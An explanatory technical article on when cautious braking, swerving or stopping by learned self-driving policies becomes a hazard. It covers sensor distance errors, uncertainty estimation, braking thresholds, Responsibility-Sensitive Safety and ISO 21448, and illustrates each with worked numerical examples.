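# Hazardous braking, swerving and stopping by self-driving policies that are unsure what is ahead

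## What a learned driving policy is and what it can be unsure of

A learned driving policy is a neural network trained on recorded driving or in simulation to drive a vehicle or plan its path. Driver-assistance systems use such networks under a person's supervision, and some robotaxis use them with nobody at the wheel. Several times a second, the network outputs the next movement based on recent sensor data. It has to do this even when the data don't make clear what is ahead, and the movement may be hard braking, a swerve or a stop. Any of these can cause a crash when traffic is close behind, even though they look careful.

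### What goes in and what comes out

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that uses images from two cameras, one with a wide field of view and one with a narrow field of view. One network reduces each image to a set of features. A second network takes the features from the last two seconds and outputs a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration, where a negative acceleration means braking. The policy maps the history *h* of images and actions to a probability distribution over the next action *a*, written *p*(*a* | *h*), so it can assign probability to several possible movements, though the vehicle can carry out only one. The networks also estimate lane lines and road edges, but these estimates are used for display, not for steering.

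A policy like this is end-to-end because it turns raw sensor data into a plan or command without hand-written driving rules. Developers of many end-to-end systems also train all the parts together, but Goff and colleagues train the feature network first and hold it fixed while the second network learns. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design, a chain of modules. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

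The chain makes a needless stop easier to investigate, because an engineer can check the list of objects that perception passed to planning for one that was not on the road. But the chain also loses information at each hand-over. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detection module typically passes on only a box and a class label. Uncertainty about the object can also be lost at this point, unless the designers included it in the interface.

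End-to-end systems have no such list by default. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, writes that when Tesla's network brakes, nobody can be certain whether the cause was a red light, a pedestrian or a missing manhole cover. That is probably a little too strong, since an engineer can edit the image, run the network again and check whether the braking goes away, though this is slower than reading a list.

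Many current designs fall between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company trains its model end-to-end but also has it output explicit objects, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems are not safe enough at the company's scale, but it gives no measured comparison of the two designs, so the dispute remains open. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the opposite approach, and notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. The checking layer may do less to prevent needless braking than it first appears. It tests plans against physical limits, traffic laws and the risk of collision, and an unnecessary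 hard stop could pass a test that mainly covers the road ahead.

Unlike a driving policy, automatic emergency braking stays idle until a collision looks imminent and then brakes. It does not choose a route, a lane or a cruising speed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes one such system, built as a last resort beside the main driving system. In simulated crossings it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a real collision, about 76%. It braked wrongly in 799 of 71,497 cases that needed no braking, about 1.1%. It waits for several urgent scans in a row before braking, which reduces false alarms but misses some real collisions. This tradeoff is defensible in a backup, because the main system should already have dealt with anything that stayed in view for longer, but it is harder to justify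 in a driving policy, which is the main system.

### Two ways of training

Imitation learning adjusts the network until its output matches what a human driver did in the same recorded situation. It quickly produces natural driving. Its best-known weakness is that small errors put the vehicle in positions that no recording contains, where the next error tends to be larger. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) add in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that dangerous events are rare in recorded driving. A motorway recording, for example, will contain many overhead signs but very few lorries stopped in the lane.

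In reinforcement learning the policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the result. Training then shifts the network towards actions that bring more reward over time. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach that trains the policy first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which is aimed at rare and dangerous cases. The reward is difficult to design because it has to combine safety, comfort and progress in one number, as Xu and colleagues observe. The weight given to each determines what the policy learns. A reward that heavily penalises hitting something in front but does not penalise being hit from behind would favour braking whenever there is doubt.

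### How each sensor measures distance

Suppose a vehicle is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a dark shape appears about 150 metres ahead. It may be a shadow, an overhead sign or a stopped lorry. A shadow lies flat on the road, a sign hangs above it and a lorry stands on it, so accurate distances to different parts of the shape would be enough to tell which it is.

Lidar comes closest to supplying them. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light covers the 300 metres there and back in one microsecond, so the delay gives the distance directly. A lorry appears as an upright wall of points, which distinguishes it from a shadow, where lidar detects only the road. Lidar can still produce false objects. *MirrorGuard* (2026) reports a deliberate attack in which mirror boards created phantom returns. Two standard detectors labelled the phantom a car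 in only 13 and 4 of 216 real scans, but in simulated drives on a straight route, the tracker in Autoware, a driving software package, reported it as a car on most runs.

Radar also times a reflection, in this case of radio waves, and it obtains relative speed from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency that motion causes. It works through rain and fog, but it measures direction less precisely. *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (2022) puts the angular resolution of good automotive radars of that time at about 1°, which spans 2.6 metres at a distance of 150 metres. Height is even harder to measure. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, explain that the small vertical opening angle makes it difficult to tell whether a vehicle could pass under an object or would hit it. The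 Doppler reading does not help, because an overhead sign and a stopped lorry are both stationary and the vehicle closes on both at the same speed. In comma.ai recordings that Scholtes and Eckstein cite, overhead structures set off two of ten automatic braking events in which the driver had not intervened. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but they confirm that the confusion happens on real roads.

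A radar can also misjudge an object's size. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, especially from concave surfaces, and Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's warning that the bottom of a drinks can may register as a large and dangerous object. Engineers can discard weak reflections, which are more often noise, and *SAFERad* (2025) examines how the threshold for doing so affects the rates of false and missed detections. A stricter threshold removes more false objects but can also remove real ones. It would not filter out the can, because the can's reflection is strong.

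A camera does not measure distance. Each pixel records the light arriving from one direction, so a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. A network has to infer distance instead. From one image, it can use the usual size of familiar things, perspective, and the point where an object meets the road. It can also compare the slightly different views from two cameras side by side (stereo), or successive frames from a moving camera (motion parallax). In Miller's example of a stopped vehicle just beyond the crest of a hill, lidar detects the vehicle as soon as the crest no longer blocks it, while a camera system needs more time to form an estimate and may brake too late.

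A policy faces depth ambiguity when the sensor data fit several distances to the same object. An end-to-end policy may never explicitly compute a distance, so the ambiguity may not appear anywhere as a number. Some methods train the network to estimate depth as a side task, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes. This gives engineers an estimate to inspect, but the estimate may still be wrong. Goff and colleagues, who used estimated depth maps to render new views for training, describe such maps as usually noisy and inaccurate.

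### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty) comes from information the sensors don't capture. At dusk and at 150 metres, the dark shape covers few pixels, and those pixels may fit the sign and the lorry equally well. Another million training images would not make them less ambiguous, but driving closer or adding a second kind of sensor would help.

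Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from too little relevant training data, so adding more of it helps. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on motorway images that is then shown a dirt track. Even if the picture is perfectly sharp, the scene is new to the network. The network will still return a steering angle, and that angle doesn't indicate that the scene is unfamiliar.

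An ordinary network outputs only its best answer, so it can be unsure in either way without any sign of this in its output. One remedy is to train it to output an error scale as well. Goff and colleagues do this with a loss based on the Laplace distribution, |*y* − *m*|/*b* + log 2*b*, where *y* is the true value, *m* is the prediction and *b* is the predicted scale. A larger *b* reduces the penalty for error but increases the logarithmic term, which discourages the network from predicting a large *b* everywhere. The network thus learns how wrong it tends to be on images like those in its training data, which captures data uncertainty reasonably well. On an image unlike any of them, *b* is no more reliable than *m*.

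Michelmore and colleagues instead ran the same image through a steering network 128 times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and compared the outputs. Their most useful measure was mutual information, which is the entropy (spread) of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. If half the runs give "left" with full certainty and the other half give "straight" with full certainty, the averaged output is an even split with an entropy of one bit. Each individual output has zero entropy, so the mutual information is one bit and the uncertainty comes from the model. If every run gives an even split, the mutual information is zero and the uncertainty comes from the data.

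On 200 hand-labelled images, this measure flagged 81% of the unsafe steering angles but also 28% of the safe ones. A vehicle that braked at every flag would therefore often have braked when its steering was fine. The test took place in a simple simulator at about 15 miles per hour, and the numbers should not carry over to current systems.

A network can also be wrong when its confidence is high. Classification networks usually end in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. Michelmore and colleagues explain that these shares, which people read as probabilities, can be high even for inputs far from anything in the training data. For example, a network that has to divide its score between shadow, sign and lorry may well assign 97% to shadow when shown an overturned trailer unlike any in its training data.

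### Ghosts, misses and the follower

If the vehicle brakes for the shadow or the sign, it has reacted to a ghost, which here means an object that is absent or not in the vehicle's path. The sign is real but counts as a ghost because it hangs above the road. "Ghost" is broader than the usual term "false positive", which Scholtes and Eckstein use only for a detected object that is not there. If the shape is a lorry and the vehicle does not react in time, that is a miss.

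Tesla's cars provide early examples of both errors. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduced a 2016 text in which Tesla explained that an overhead sign on a rise in the road "often looks like a collision course" to the car, and that by the time the car is close enough for the slope to change, it is too late to brake. Earlier that year, a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into the side of a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Accounts differ on why the system missed the lorry. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Uses Radar For Safety, Can Exit Highways* reported that it had confused the lorry with a road sign, whereas Miller cites investigators' finding that the cameras failed to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky.

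A defensive manoeuvre is braking, swerving, stopping or waiting that the policy chooses to lower the risk from a possible obstacle. It can be the right choice even if the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, because the policy has to act on the information it has at the time. The burden falls largely on the follower, the road user directly behind. The follower may see an open road and then brake lights, and cannot know that the policy was unable to distinguish a sign from a lorry. HotHardware's *Tesla Autopilot 8.0 Gains Radar-Centric Safety Upgrade* quotes Tesla acknowledging that frequent unnecessary braking would be very annoying at best and could cause injury at worst.

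A vehicle can wait for better data only for a while. From 30 metres per second, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 225 metres and a hard one at 6 m/s² takes 75. At 150 metres from the shape, the vehicle can no longer stop gently in time, and the longer it waits, the harder it must brake if the shape is a lorry. Braking at once avoids that harder stop, but if the shape is a shadow, it needlessly puts the vehicle behind at risk. When does acting cautiously on such doubt create more risk than it removes?

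## Deciding when a cautious manoeuvre is a hazard

A cautious manoeuvre is a hazard when the danger it creates for other road users outweighs the danger from the possible obstacle. To judge a particular case, an investigator has to establish what was really on the road and what information the vehicle could have had when it acted, including about road users behind it.

### A test for hazardous caution

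A cautious manoeuvre is justified if it had the lowest expected harm of the options open to the vehicle, given the data its sensors had captured by the time it decided. Expected harm is the probability of each possible crash multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone involved, including people in the vehicle behind. The manoeuvre is still justified if what looked like a lorry turns out to be a shadow. If another option had lower expected harm, the vehicle was over-cautious.

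Over-caution is harmless if it costs only time and comfort. It is hazardous if it causes a crash, or if the follower escapes one only by emergency braking or a swerve. Four cases at motorway speed show how the test works:

| What happened | Class |
|---|---|
| The shape could be a lorry or a sign. The road behind is empty and the vehicle brakes hard. It is a sign. | Justified caution |
| Lidar shows flat road, but the vehicle brakes hard for a shadow. The road behind is empty. | Harmless over-caution |
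| Lidar shows flat road, but the vehicle brakes hard for a shadow. A car one second behind runs into it. | Hazardous over-caution |
| The shape is probably a sign, there is room to slow gently, and a motorcycle is close behind. The vehicle brakes hard and the rider has to swerve. It is a lorry. | Hazardous over-caution, although the obstacle was real |

"Knowable" includes information that the vehicle's sensors captured but the policy did not use. If the lidar data ruled out an obstacle and the network ignored them, the vehicle could have known that the obstacle was a ghost. It could also have known about a following vehicle in plain view of a rear camera that the policy does not use.

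Knowing what was really ahead rarely shows whether a single manoeuvre was reasonable, because a sensible decision can turn out to be needless. It is much more informative over many cases. Suppose a policy brakes hard whenever it estimates a 10% chance of a real obstacle. About one in ten of those events should involve a real obstacle. If only one in a thousand does, the estimates were a hundred times too high and the data didn't justify the braking.

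A bad policy can also look harmless because the road behind the car is empty. Someone assessing the policy, and not just the event, should therefore replay the scene with another vehicle following one second behind.

### What hard braking does to the follower

Two cars travel at 30 m/s with a 30 m gap, which is a headway of one second. The first brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The follower reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard.

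During those 1.5 seconds the first car slows to 21 m/s and the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 1.5² = 6.75 m, to 23.25 m. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower stays 9 m/s faster and closes the remaining gap in about 2.6 seconds. The cars collide about 4.1 seconds after the first car began braking, when it is travelling at 5.5 m/s and the follower at 14.5 m/s.

To avoid the collision, the follower needs a gap of at least 45 m, the distance it covers before it reacts (30 m/s × 1.5 s). The two braking distances are equal and cancel out, so the headway has to be at least as long as the reaction time. A slightly shorter gap of 40 m still leads to a substantial impact, with the follower hitting the stopped car at 7.7 m/s.

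Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, does not reveal this hazard before the braking starts, because the two cars have the same speed and the figure is infinite. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. An emergency brake set to act at a time to collision of two seconds would let the gap shrink to 2 cm. An investigator should record the headway instead.

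In a milder case, the first car loses only 9 m/s over two seconds and continues at 21 m/s. If the follower again reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 11 m before the speeds match. The cars collide only if the follower was less than 11 m behind, a headway under 0.4 seconds. A loss of 9 m/s is close to the upper end of the typical speed losses in the Tesla complaints summarised in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identified no collisions in those complaints.

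The first car still brakes firmly in this milder case, at 4.5 m/s², and the follower stays safe mainly because the braking ends early. A policy that releases the brakes as soon as a ghost disappears is therefore much less dangerous than one that completes the stop.

The calculation assumes an attentive driver, equal braking and only two cars. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², the gap needed for the full stop rises from 45 m to 60 m. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how each driver in a line of cars reacts later than the one in front, so the first follower may stop in time while a car further back does not. A recording that ends when the first follower has stopped safely can miss that crash.

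### The braking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real and *q* the probability that hard braking causes a rear-end crash. Let *C*_front and *C*_rear be the costs of the two crashes. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p*·*C*_front. Hard braking avoids the crash in front but has an expected cost of *q*·*C*_rear. The vehicle should therefore brake hard when

*p*·*C*_front > *q*·*C*_rear,

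or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds *q*·*C*_rear / *C*_front. With equal brakes and a full stop, *q* is the probability that the follower's reaction time is longer than its headway.

In this example, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, hitting a stopped lorry does 100 units of harm, and the probability that a lorry is there is 10%. If the vehicle brakes hard, a car two seconds behind has a 10% chance of hitting it, which would do 10 units of harm. Hard braking is justified when the probability of a lorry is above 0.1 × 10 / 100 = 1%, so the vehicle should brake hard. If a motorcycle is 0.7 seconds behind instead, the chance of a crash rises to 60%, and the harm rises to 80 units because the rider has no bodywork for protection. The threshold rises to 0.6 × 80 / 100 = 48%, so the vehicle should not brake hard, even though its view of the road ahead is the same.

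The rule depends on several assumptions, which fail in different directions:

- It assumes that braking always prevents the crash in front. From 60 m away at 30 m/s, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² still hits the lorry at 13 m/s. Braking then only reduces the harm, and *p*·*C*_front should shrink to the part of the harm that it prevents.
- It assumes that carrying on is safe for the follower. But a vehicle that hits a lorry stops almost at once, and the follower may well hit it too. That harm belongs in *C*_front and lowers the threshold.
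- It assumes that *p* is accurate. A detector's error rates do not give *p* unless one also knows how often real obstacles occur. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* braked wrongly in only 1.1% of harmless crossings. But if one crossing in 10,000 were truly dangerous (an assumed rate), it would brake wrongly about 110 times per 10,000 crossings and correctly less than once. The chance that any given braking was needed would be under 1%.
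- It assumes that one scale can hold both costs. Weighing a passenger's injury against a motorcyclist's is an ethical choice, and a developer who quietly discounts harm to followers will get a policy that brakes more.

The rule also leaves out every option except hard braking and carrying on.

### Easing off to gain time

The vehicle from the earlier example is travelling at 30 m/s with an unclear shape 150 m ahead. If it holds its speed, it can wait 2.5 seconds before it must begin a hard stop at 6 m/s², 75 m from the shape. If it slows at 2 m/s² while it waits, it has about 4.4 seconds and gets to within 37 m before it must brake hard. The shape spans about twice as many pixels in each direction at 37 m as it does at 75 m.

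The illustrative numbers can be extended to this third option. Suppose that after the longer look the policy misreads 5% of real obstacles as ghosts and 5% of ghosts as real obstacles. With *p* at 10%, it hits an obstacle in 0.5% of such encounters and brakes hard in 14% of them instead of all of them. Leaving out the small risk from the easing itself, the expected costs are:

| Option | Nobody behind | Car 2 s behind | Motorcycle 0.7 s behind |
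|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Brake hard at once | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| Ease off, then decide | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

With nobody behind, hard braking is best, because no benefit of waiting justifies even a small chance of a miss. With a car at a comfortable distance, hard braking and easing off are close enough that different guesses could change which is better. With the motorcycle, easing off is clearly better than both alternatives.

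In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye explain that manufacturers tune emergency braking to have very few false alarms, and accept more misses, because sudden braking for something that isn't there can get the car hit from behind. The paper proposes braking earlier and limiting how fast the deceleration builds up, so that a false alarm neither jolts the driver nor surprises the driver behind. The system could then react to weaker evidence and miss fewer real vehicles. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper's claim that it would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes is an estimate, not a test result.

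A planner can also choose movements that help reduce its uncertainty. The method in *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) penalises remaining uncertainty, which favours informative movements, and keeps a larger safety margin while the planner is unsure. Both effects fade as the uncertainty falls. In 5,000 simulations of merging and of junctions without signals, collision rates were 1.2% and 1.4%, the lowest among the methods compared. The uncertainty was about how another driver would behave, so the result supports the general idea but does not show that it works when a distance is unclear.

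Easing off does not help when an object first appears 60 m ahead. It helps with data uncertainty but may do little for model uncertainty, since an overturned trailer unlike anything in the training data can be just as unfamiliar at 37 m. Easing off also brings the vehicle behind closer. If the car slows for 4.4 seconds and a follower reacts 1.5 seconds late, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 m, and the motorcycle's gap was only 21 m.

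If the car slows gently at first but then has to stop, a following driver who copies every change of speed 1.5 seconds late still needs a 45 m gap from the start. The early brake lights help only if that driver reacts faster to the hard braking or drops back beforehand. Most of the benefit of slowing gently comes from avoiding stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

### The safe-distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

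Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed as a formal version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*_r·*ρ* + ½·*a*_acc·*ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρ*·*a*_acc)² / (2·*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2·*b*_max),

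or zero if this is negative. Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at *a*_acc during that time and then brakes at only *b*_min, while the front car brakes at *b*_max. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

With no acceleration and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the formula gives the 45 m found earlier. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car only at 6 m/s², the safe gap grows to about 64 m. A very large *b*_max would make the rule safe against almost any front car, but the gaps would be too long for normal traffic, so the paper argues that regulators should set the values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used a theorem prover to verify that cars obeying the longitudinal rule do not collide,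 as long as they match the model's assumptions.

The front car also has a duty not to brake harder than *b*_max, but below that limit it needs no reason to brake. With *b*_max at 8 m/s², the rule permits a needless stop at 6 m/s², and the follower 30 m behind is the one breaking it. This follows from the model's design, which gives the front car no duty to speed up for a car approaching from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a duty could contradict the duty to brake for a car in front. Leaving it out lets a vehicle check its duties towards each neighbour separately.

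In its section on sensing, the paper defines a "safety-critic ghost" as a harmless situation that the sensing system takes for a dangerous one. Such a ghost might be dangerous when the vehicle is travelling fast and brakes hard for no reason with a car behind it. The paper proposes a majority vote among three sensing subsystems. If each produces such a ghost with probability *e*, and any two do so together with probability at most *c*·*e*², the vote is wrong with probability at most 3·*c*·*e*². For *e* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1 (independent errors), that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

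This result depends mostly on the subsystems failing independently. If a second subsystem fails in 1% of the cases in which the first does, the bound becomes 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times worse. An overhead sign at dusk could plausibly cause radar and camera to fail together. A single end-to-end network that blends all the sensor data has no separate votes to count.

### Blaming the follower

The follower in the worked example was too close, and under RSS it is responsible for the crash. This rule makes sense because only the follower can set the gap, and it needs to be ready for a front car that brakes for a child. Blaming the front car whenever its reason for braking proved mistaken might also make drivers hesitate to brake when they should.

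Legal fault and causal contribution are nevertheless separate questions. Fault depends on who broke a duty, and the answer can vary between countries and with the circumstances, whereas causal contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise. Either a 45 m gap or the absence of needless braking would have prevented the crash, so the shorter gap and the braking both contributed, though a developer can change only the braking.

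A developer also has to expect short gaps between cars. In discussing how far a car should stay from the one in front, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that drivers on ordinary highways often keep much less than 45 m at 30 m/s. They offer no measurements, but a policy that assumes all following drivers keep the safe distance does not match how people drive on those highways.

Counting only at-fault collisions can miss the danger of abrupt braking. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an emergency brake to a learned driving policy and ran the policy with and without it through the same 150 simulated scenes. In the first set of runs, scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 35 to 12 with the brake, but scenes in which another vehicle hit the automated one from behind rose from 15 to 25. The benchmark does not class those rear-end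 collisions as at fault, although the paper acknowledges that abrupt braking would be a hazard on real roads.

The emergency brake still did more good than harm on a simple count. In some of the ten additional rear-end scenes, the car may have braked for a real obstacle, which the test above could class as justified. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the brake's thresholds on the same scenes. Anyone comparing two policies should count all crashes, with and without the manoeuvre, and record fault separately.

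### Swerving and stopping in a lane

A swerve mainly endangers people in the next lane. Moving 3.5 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², then straightening up, takes about 2.2 seconds. At 30 m/s the vehicle covers 65 m in that time, slightly less than the 75 m it needs for a hard stop, so a swerve can look like the better option. The threshold has the same form as before, but *q* is now the probability of hitting someone alongside or forcing a vehicle behind into a crash.

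Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) requires a vehicle to veer into the next lane if that avoids a crash without causing a different one. Any evasive manoeuvre must also respect the vehicle's duties to all other road users. When the obstacle is a ghost, there is no crash to avoid, so a collision caused by the swerve has no offsetting benefit. A vehicle that moves sideways into an occupied lane has also broken the rule itself, so the follower's short gap is no longer a defence.

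A vehicle that stops in a live lane remains a hazard for as long as it stays there. A driver approaching at 30 m/s with the same reaction time and brakes needs 120 m to stop (45 m before reacting and 75 m of braking), far more than the 45 m gap that is enough for a follower already slowing behind the vehicle. If a crest limits the view to 100 m, the approaching driver hits the stationary vehicle at about 15 m/s.

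Each arriving driver also adds to the risk of a crash. At an assumed flow of 1,200 vehicles an hour, 100 drivers approach in five minutes. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to stop, the chance that at least one would fail is nearly 10%. A justified stop can therefore become hazardous if the vehicle stays after the doubt has cleared, or if it could have reached the hard shoulder.

### How ISO 21448 classes the failure

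A vehicle can brake for an object that isn't there even when all its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, does not cover this because it deals with malfunctions. The companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits in how well the system performs, and the standard expressly includes insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence.

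A functional insufficiency produces a wrong output when the scene contains a triggering condition. For example, a radar that measures height poorly (the insufficiency) may detect a sign above a motorway (the triggering condition) and wrongly report an object in the vehicle's path. The vehicle then brakes hard without need, which is the hazardous behaviour. This causes harm if another vehicle is following closely and nobody regains control in time. An early draft by ISO (2017) used nearly the same example, an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

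The standard treats a driver following close behind as part of the scenario, a condition that contributes to the harm. The source of the harm is the hazard created by the self-driving vehicle's own behaviour. The manufacturer therefore still has to analyse unintended braking as a hazard, even if the following driver would be legally at fault. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by other road users.

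ISO asks for acceptance criteria for such braking, not its complete elimination. These may be a maximum number of incidents per hour or physical limits beyond which a behaviour counts as hazardous. One of its examples decides how strongly a lane-keeping system may steer by comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind. The draft standard (ISO, 2021) includes a worked example on setting an acceptable rate of false activations for emergency braking. For a driving policy, a rate alone would be too crude, because it would count a brief slowing on an empty road the same as a full stop in front of a motorcycle. A criterion that combines the speed lost with the following vehicle's headway would distinguish them.

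The analysis also has to locate the insufficiency. In an end-to-end policy with no object list to inspect, engineers have to work out how uncertainty about a distance led to a command to brake.

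## How an unresolved distance becomes braking, swerving or hesitation

An unclear distance can lead to a hazardous manoeuvre at several stages. An error in the distance may place an object in the vehicle's lane, or a forecast may enlarge an error that was harmless. The policy may also respond badly to a correct distance, or a safety layer may replace a sensible plan with hard braking. The braking can look the same in all of these cases, so an investigator needs records of the camera's pitch, the candidate plans and their scores, and the command before and after each check, as well as the brake log.

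### How a small pitch error becomes a large distance error

A camera system can infer distance from the point where an object meets the road. *Improved and efficient inter-vehicle distance estimation using road gradients* (2021) gives the formula for a flat road, which in pixels is

*Z* = *f*·*h* / *y*,

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *h* the camera's height and *y* the number of pixels between the horizon and the object's lowest edge. With a camera 1.4 m above the road and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 60 m away meets the road 23 pixels below the horizon. At 120 m it is only 12 pixels below.

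If the camera points slightly higher or lower than the software assumes, the software puts the horizon in the wrong place. For a small pitch error *δ* in radians, the error in estimated distance is about *Z*²·*δ*/*h*, where *Z* is the true distance and *h* is the camera's height above the road. A pitch error of 0.1° moves the horizon by less than two pixels, but it changes the estimated distance by about 4.5 m at 60 m and 18 m at 120 m. Calculated without the approximation, a car 120 m away appears at 104 m or 141 m, depending on the direction of the error. On a car with 2.8 m between its axles, luggage or light braking can easily tilt the camera by 0.1°, because one end has to sink by only 5 mm.

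The road can cause the same error even when the camera is perfectly aligned. If the car ahead is 120 m away, in a dip where the road is 30 cm lower than it is under the camera, the formula gives a distance of 99 m.

The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) explains that distance error also grows with the square of distance when a system relies on an object's known width or on two cameras side by side. If a car 1.8 m wide spans 15 pixels at 120 m, misjudging that width by one pixel changes the distance by about 8 m. Assuming the wrong width for the object adds further error. A system that mistakes a lorry 2.5 m wide at 120 m for a car 1.8 m wide will place it at 86 m.

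Errors in distance also produce errors in closing speed, which often matters more for braking than distance does. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua derived limits on the accuracy of both for single-camera cruise control. If the pitch error changes by 0.1° over half a second, a car 60 m ahead seems to move by 4.5 m, which gives a false closing speed of 9 m/s.

A network may learn to correct only partly for camera pitch. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) examined an early depth network, MonoDepth, by cropping images higher or lower to imitate a tilted camera. The network's depth maps reflected about 71% of the change in pitch, and its distances to obstacles shifted as well. If a car's nose dips by 1° under hard braking and the network misses 29% of that, an obstacle at 60 m appears at about 77 m. The policy could then ease the brakes,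 which lets the nose rise and makes the obstacle appear close again. The logs would show a pulsing brake command that follows the pitch recorded by the car's inertial sensor. Newer networks may correct better, but checking the logs for this pattern takes little effort. The check matters most for cars with no radar or lidar to compare with the camera, such as Tesla's since its move to cameras alone.

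### How a bend puts a parked car in the lane

On a straight road, a distance error shifts an object's estimated position mostly forwards or backwards along its lane. On a bend, the line of sight cuts across the road, so the same error also shifts the estimated position sideways, by roughly the distance error multiplied by *Z*/(2*R*), where *Z* is the distance to the object and *R* is the radius of the bend.

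For example, a car might be parked on the outer edge of a left-hand bend with a radius of 300 m, 120 m from the self-driving car in a straight line. The centre of the parked car is 3 m from the centre of the lane, so if the lane is 3.5 m wide and the parked car 1.8 m wide, the car is clear of the lane by 35 cm. With the 0.1° pitch error that shortens 120 m to 104 m, the parked car appears almost exactly in the middle of the lane. The policy then has good reason to brake, even though the lane is clear.

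An error in the other direction makes a car parked on the inside of the bend appear to be in the lane. Distance errors can also make a real obstacle in the lane appear to be outside it. A car stopped in the middle of the lane at 120 m, but estimated to be at 104 m, appears 2.7 m towards the inside of the bend, just clear of the lane.

The error shrinks as the vehicle approaches, which makes it detectable. At 60 m, the car on the outer edge overlaps the lane by only about 25 cm. At 20 m/s, the vehicle covers those 60 m in three seconds, during which the parked car seems to slide 2.4 m sideways. An engineer can therefore search the logs for stationary objects with a recorded sideways speed and check whether they cluster on bends.

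When an end-to-end policy has no estimated positions to search, a practical substitute is to shift the recorded image up or down by a few pixels and run the network again. If a two-pixel shift makes the planned braking appear or disappear, the policy is sensitive to pitch.

### How a forecast enlarges the error

An object can also trigger braking while its estimated position is still outside the lane, because many systems plan around where they predict it will be in a few seconds. On the same bend, with the same error, a car parked on the inside edge appears to move from 5.4 m to 3.2 m from the lane's centre in three seconds. A forecast that extends this false movement for another two seconds puts the parked car in the lane.

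Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, measured how much braking such an error can cause. In a security experiment, they shifted the perceived position of a vehicle in the neighbouring lane towards the automated vehicle's lane. They used closed-loop simulation, in which the automated vehicle's reactions affected what happened next. It braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. Its speed fell by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h with nothing in its way.

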